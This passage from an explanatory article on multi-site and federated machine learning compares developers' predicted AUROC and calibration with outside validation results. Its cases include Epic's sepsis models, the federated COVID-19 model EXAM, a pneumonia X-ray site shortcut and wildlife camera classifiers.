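- The agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its reward. This excludes compounding errors and performative prediction.
- The theorem holds for almost all environments, not all, and it does not show how an agent could learn a causal model from local data.

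*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the third limit by covering agents whose actions change the state. The paper proves that an agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals over many steps must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the environment's rules stay the same, so the result does not cover an agent that is unsure which environment it is in.

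## What happened when locally trained models were deployed

Most published comparisons of a model's later performance with what its developer predicted come from hospitals. The largest concerns Epic, an American company whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients. Epic also offers its customers models that predict, for example, which patients will get worse or return to hospital. It trains these models on data from a few hospitals, so they are an example of training on data from few sites, not of federated learning.

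*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies that tested these models on over 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. It compared AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

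| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Pooled result of the outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The forecast for deterioration was almost exactly right, while the one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was far too high. The sepsis model's eleven test results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's interval. The pooled figure's 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is for the average hospital. A rough 95% interval for the next hospital, based on the spread of the eleven results, is 0.50 to 0.79. Even that may be too narrow, because nine of the results come from one hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan.

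In one of the Michigan tests, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at the chosen alert threshold, and 6.6% of patients had sepsis. Among 1,000 such patients, it would flag 22 of the 66 with sepsis and 159 of the 934 without it.

These results cannot be divided among the three gaps. Epic's development hospitals may have been unrepresentative, which would contribute to the participation gap if they were a random sample and to the shift gap if they were not. Patients and treatments may also have changed since training. Part of the difference may belong to none of the gaps, because the gaps add up to the total difference only if every score uses the same definition of a right answer. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, according to Michigan Medicine's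 *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The timing of a prediction matters because the original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order can then raise the model's score. Predictions made after that point can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that, in a later study, the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

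Across the nine networked hospitals, the model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The lower scores suggest that patients with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart in hospitals with sicker patients. A higher rate of sepsis does not lower AUROC by itself, because AUROC measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis above a patient without it.

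### The newer sepsis model

Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that four health systems had independently validated its current sepsis model, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes the reply. The validation is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 hospital visits. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own:

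| Health system | AUROC, one score per visit | AUROC, every prediction counted | Threshold that detects 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.72 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.79 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.76 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.83 | 35 | 20% |

With one score per visit, Epic's forecast was slightly too high for one system and too low for two. But all four systems had first fine-tuned the model on their own past patients, which made them participating agents. The study therefore tests the forecast for new patients at known sites and, as Wong and colleagues say, provides no evidence about the model at a hospital that installs it without fine-tuning.

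The new model did better than the old one at every site. But the comparison with the meta-analysis exaggerates the improvement, because the old model also scored higher here (AUROC 0.65 to 0.84) than in most earlier tests. At Michigan, the same model scores 0.82 on the same patients if each visit counts once and 0.72 if each prediction does. A forecast that does not specify the counting method could therefore be off by 0.10 even if the patients stay the same.

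These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the new model's predictions in that hour are unreliable without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If the model detects 60% of the remaining 70%, it detects about 42% of all cases.

The thresholds also show that a score of 30 means different things at different sites. If Michigan raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, it would detect fewer than 60% of its cases.

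The model was raising alerts during the study, so its alerts could influence the evaluation. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. They also note that the old model had been raising alerts before then.

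### Federated models inside and outside the federation

The best-known federated study in medicine dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained a model called EXAM at 20 institutions on four continents. From a chest X-ray, blood tests and other measurements, it predicted how much oxygen support a patient would need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at the emergency department. Each institution kept its data and set aside 20% of its cases for testing. The institutions also trained models on their own data alone, which gives these average AUROCs for the 24-hour prediction:

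| Training | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One institution alone | Its own new patients | 0.795 |
| One institution alone | Patients of all participating institutions | 0.667 |
| Federated | Patients of all participating institutions | 0.920 |
| Federated | Patients of three outside hospitals | 0.944 |

The first two rows show how far an institution would misjudge its own model. If it validated the model on its own patients, it would expect an AUROC of about 0.80, but the model would achieve about 0.66 on other institutions' patients alone. If the 20 institutions represent the population of interest, this difference of more than 0.13 is close to a pure participation gap for a single agent. The size of an institution's dataset explained only part of how well its model did elsewhere (correlation 0.43).

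In the last two rows the gap is negative because the federated model did better at hospitals that had not trained it. It might not do as well everywhere. The three outside hospitals were all in Massachusetts and shared an ethics board with five of the training hospitals. The project had also used that hospital group's data to rescale the patients' measurements for the model. Dayan and colleagues state that the outside hospitals had different kinds of patients, but these hospitals were still much closer to the training data than a hospital in a new country would be.

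The averages also combine results based on very different amounts of evidence. The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per institution, so the smallest had about five test cases and the largest about 600. The share of patients who tested positive for the virus ranged from 5% to 100%. If easy or difficult cases are more common at some institutions, the average AUROC can depend on which hospitals are used for testing, even if the model handles each kind of case equally well at every hospital.

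EXAM's tests used past records, so they estimate how the model would have ranked patients but don't show how doctors would have responded. The paper describes the model as suitable only for research. The model also partly learned to predict what doctors did at the time, because its labels reflected the high-flow oxygen that many patients received as a precaution early in the pandemic. If practice changed later, the same patient would get a different label, which is concept shift.

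Another federated study from 2021, *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT*, trained its model on data from three hospitals in Hong Kong and tested it on four datasets from farther away, in mainland China and Germany. But the seven centres contributed only 132 patients in total, or about 19 each, so only a large difference between individual centres could be distinguished from chance.

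Some newer studies are larger but do not include outside hospitals. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample of 21 hospitals* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data from 17,022 patients in Brazil. Federated training raised AUROC over training at each hospital alone by an average of 0.060 for a neural network, 0.053 for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and only 0.002 for logistic regression (a simple weighted sum of risk factors). Most of the substantial gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. This is good evidence that a small hospital benefits from joining. However, all the scores come from participating hospitals, so they do not measure the participation gap.

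Ma and colleagues tested their topology-aware method, described earlier, on brain tumours at institutions outside the federation. The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, a competition on the same kind of task, ran such tests on a much larger scale. Its organisers sent models to hospitals, which tested them on their own scans and returned the scores. According to *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, the challenge compared 41 models this way at 32 sites on six continents. Ordinary competitions use scans acquired under controlled conditions at a few institutions. *OpenFL*, which describes the software behind the federation, notes that it often remains unclear how well even the winner performs on routine clinical data.

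In this competition, the testing was federated, but the teams had trained their models centrally on a shared collection of scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models did well on average across the sites but failed on particular kinds of data. A forecast based on the average would therefore have been reasonable for most sites but badly wrong for some patients. Because the sites had chosen to join the project, the competition also cannot show how the models would do at hospitals without the staff or equipment to take part.

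### When the model recognises the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a well-known real example similar to the scanner shortcut described earlier. The researchers pooled X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital and trained a neural network on them centrally. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

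About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have had an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled data, because most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient come from different institutions. Within either institution, it would score 0.5, because it gives all the patients there the same rank. The network could identify the institution almost perfectly, so it had the information needed to use this shortcut.

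Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by selecting X-rays to vary only the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training institutions. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When one rate was ten times the other, the model scored higher on its own test data but not in Indiana. This experiment identifies a cause more clearly than any of the other hospital studies here, but it does not separate the participation gap from the shift gap, because the three institutions were chosen for their available data and are not a random sample of hospitals.

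A federation can avoid part of the problem by computing AUROC separately at each hospital and averaging the results. A model can't raise this score just by using site markers to identify where each patient was treated, as it can when the federation pools predictions before computing AUROC.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Doctors often need to know how likely a complication is, which AUROC does not measure. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the complication. If a hospital halved all of a calibrated model's probabilities, the model would predict half the actual risk, but AUROC would stay the same because every patient would keep the same rank.

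Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, examined both properties for 35,702 adults at three Japanese hospitals. Their models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital or have another major complication, such as an infection or an unplanned second operation, within 30 days. This happened to 10.9% of patients. The training was central, and the main test used a procedure known as leave-one-site-out:

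1. Set one hospital aside and train and calibrate a model on the other two.
2. Test the model at the hospital that was set aside, without any adjustment.
3. Repeat until each hospital has served as the test site once.

With data from before, during and shortly after the operation, the models had an AUROC of 0.810 to 0.817 at hospitals left out of training. When all the patients were split at random, so that every hospital was in both the training and test sets, the AUROC was 0.808 to 0.825. The participation gap in ranking patients was therefore close to zero.

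The probabilities transferred less well. To check them, researchers commonly fit the equation

ln(o/(1 − o)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the predicted risk and o is the share of patients with that predicted risk who have a complication. The intercept a should be 0 and the slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. For one of the models, which combines many decision trees, a was −0.367 and b was 0.902 across the three hospitals. For logistic regression at the smallest hospital, they were 0.582 and 1.238. If both numbers come from the same fit, they imply these rates:

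| Predicted risk | Actual rate, tree model at all three hospitals | Actual rate, logistic regression at the smallest hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 16.6% | 24.3% |
| 50% | 40.9% | 64.2% |

The tree model overestimates high risks, and logistic regression underestimates them at the smallest hospital. The equation keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so neither error changes the AUROC at a single hospital. If the staff re-examined every patient with a predicted risk above some limit, they would see more patients than intended with the tree model and fewer with logistic regression.

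New hospitals may not explain all of the error. In the random split, where every hospital contributed to training, the slopes were still 0.887 to 0.954, compared with 0.875 to 0.902 at hospitals excluded from training. A third test split the data by time. Models trained on patients from all three hospitals up to the end of 2023 had slopes of 1.000 to 1.048 and intercepts close to 0 on patients from January 2024 to March 2025. At hospitals included in training, the passage of time added very little to the shift gap over those 15 months.

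A team that ran only the test over time would have concluded that the model's probabilities were reliable, without learning how reliable they would be at another hospital. A team could also make the reverse mistake, because a hospital that contributed to training may not need the correction that a new one does. Correcting a and b requires labelled patients from the new hospital, but the team can leave the rest of the model unchanged.

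Leave-one-site-out testing suits federations because the server only has to exclude one agent from each training run. With 20 agents, this means training 20 models. The result is an estimate for the training procedure rather than a test of the final model, which normally trains on all 20 agents and leaves none unseen. The estimate may be slightly pessimistic, since each test model learns from one agent fewer. It may also be much too optimistic if the agents are alike. The three Japanese hospitals belong to the same medical school, and Nishino and colleagues warn that results could differ at community hospitals or in other countries. Their margins of error do not cover such differences, because the researchers resampled patients while keeping the models and hospitals fixed.

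Simpler models tested at a larger scale can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. The news site Libnanews describes a 2019 test of a British surgical risk score on 360,140 patients in New Zealand. The score's AUROC was 0.906, but its predicted risks did not match the death rates there.

### Phones and wildlife cameras

The Google keyboard experiment described earlier is a federated case from outside medicine, but its shortfall in useful clicks cannot be attributed to one gap. A wildlife camera study allows a cleaner comparison, although its classifier was trained centrally. The cameras stay in one place and take a photograph when an animal passes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained the classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on photographs taken at those locations on other days and on photographs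 from new locations in the same region. Its error rate was about 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones.

Since the region and the type of equipment stayed the same, most of the 22-point difference is probably a participation gap. It is far larger than the gaps of up to 3 points that Yuan and colleagues measured on their six tasks. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, so a classifier can learn which animals usually appear in front of which background. When the researchers cropped the photographs to show little more than the animal, the error rate fell to about 8% at the old locations and 20% at new ones. A team that validated the classifier only at the old locations would still have underestimated its error rate at new ones by more than half.
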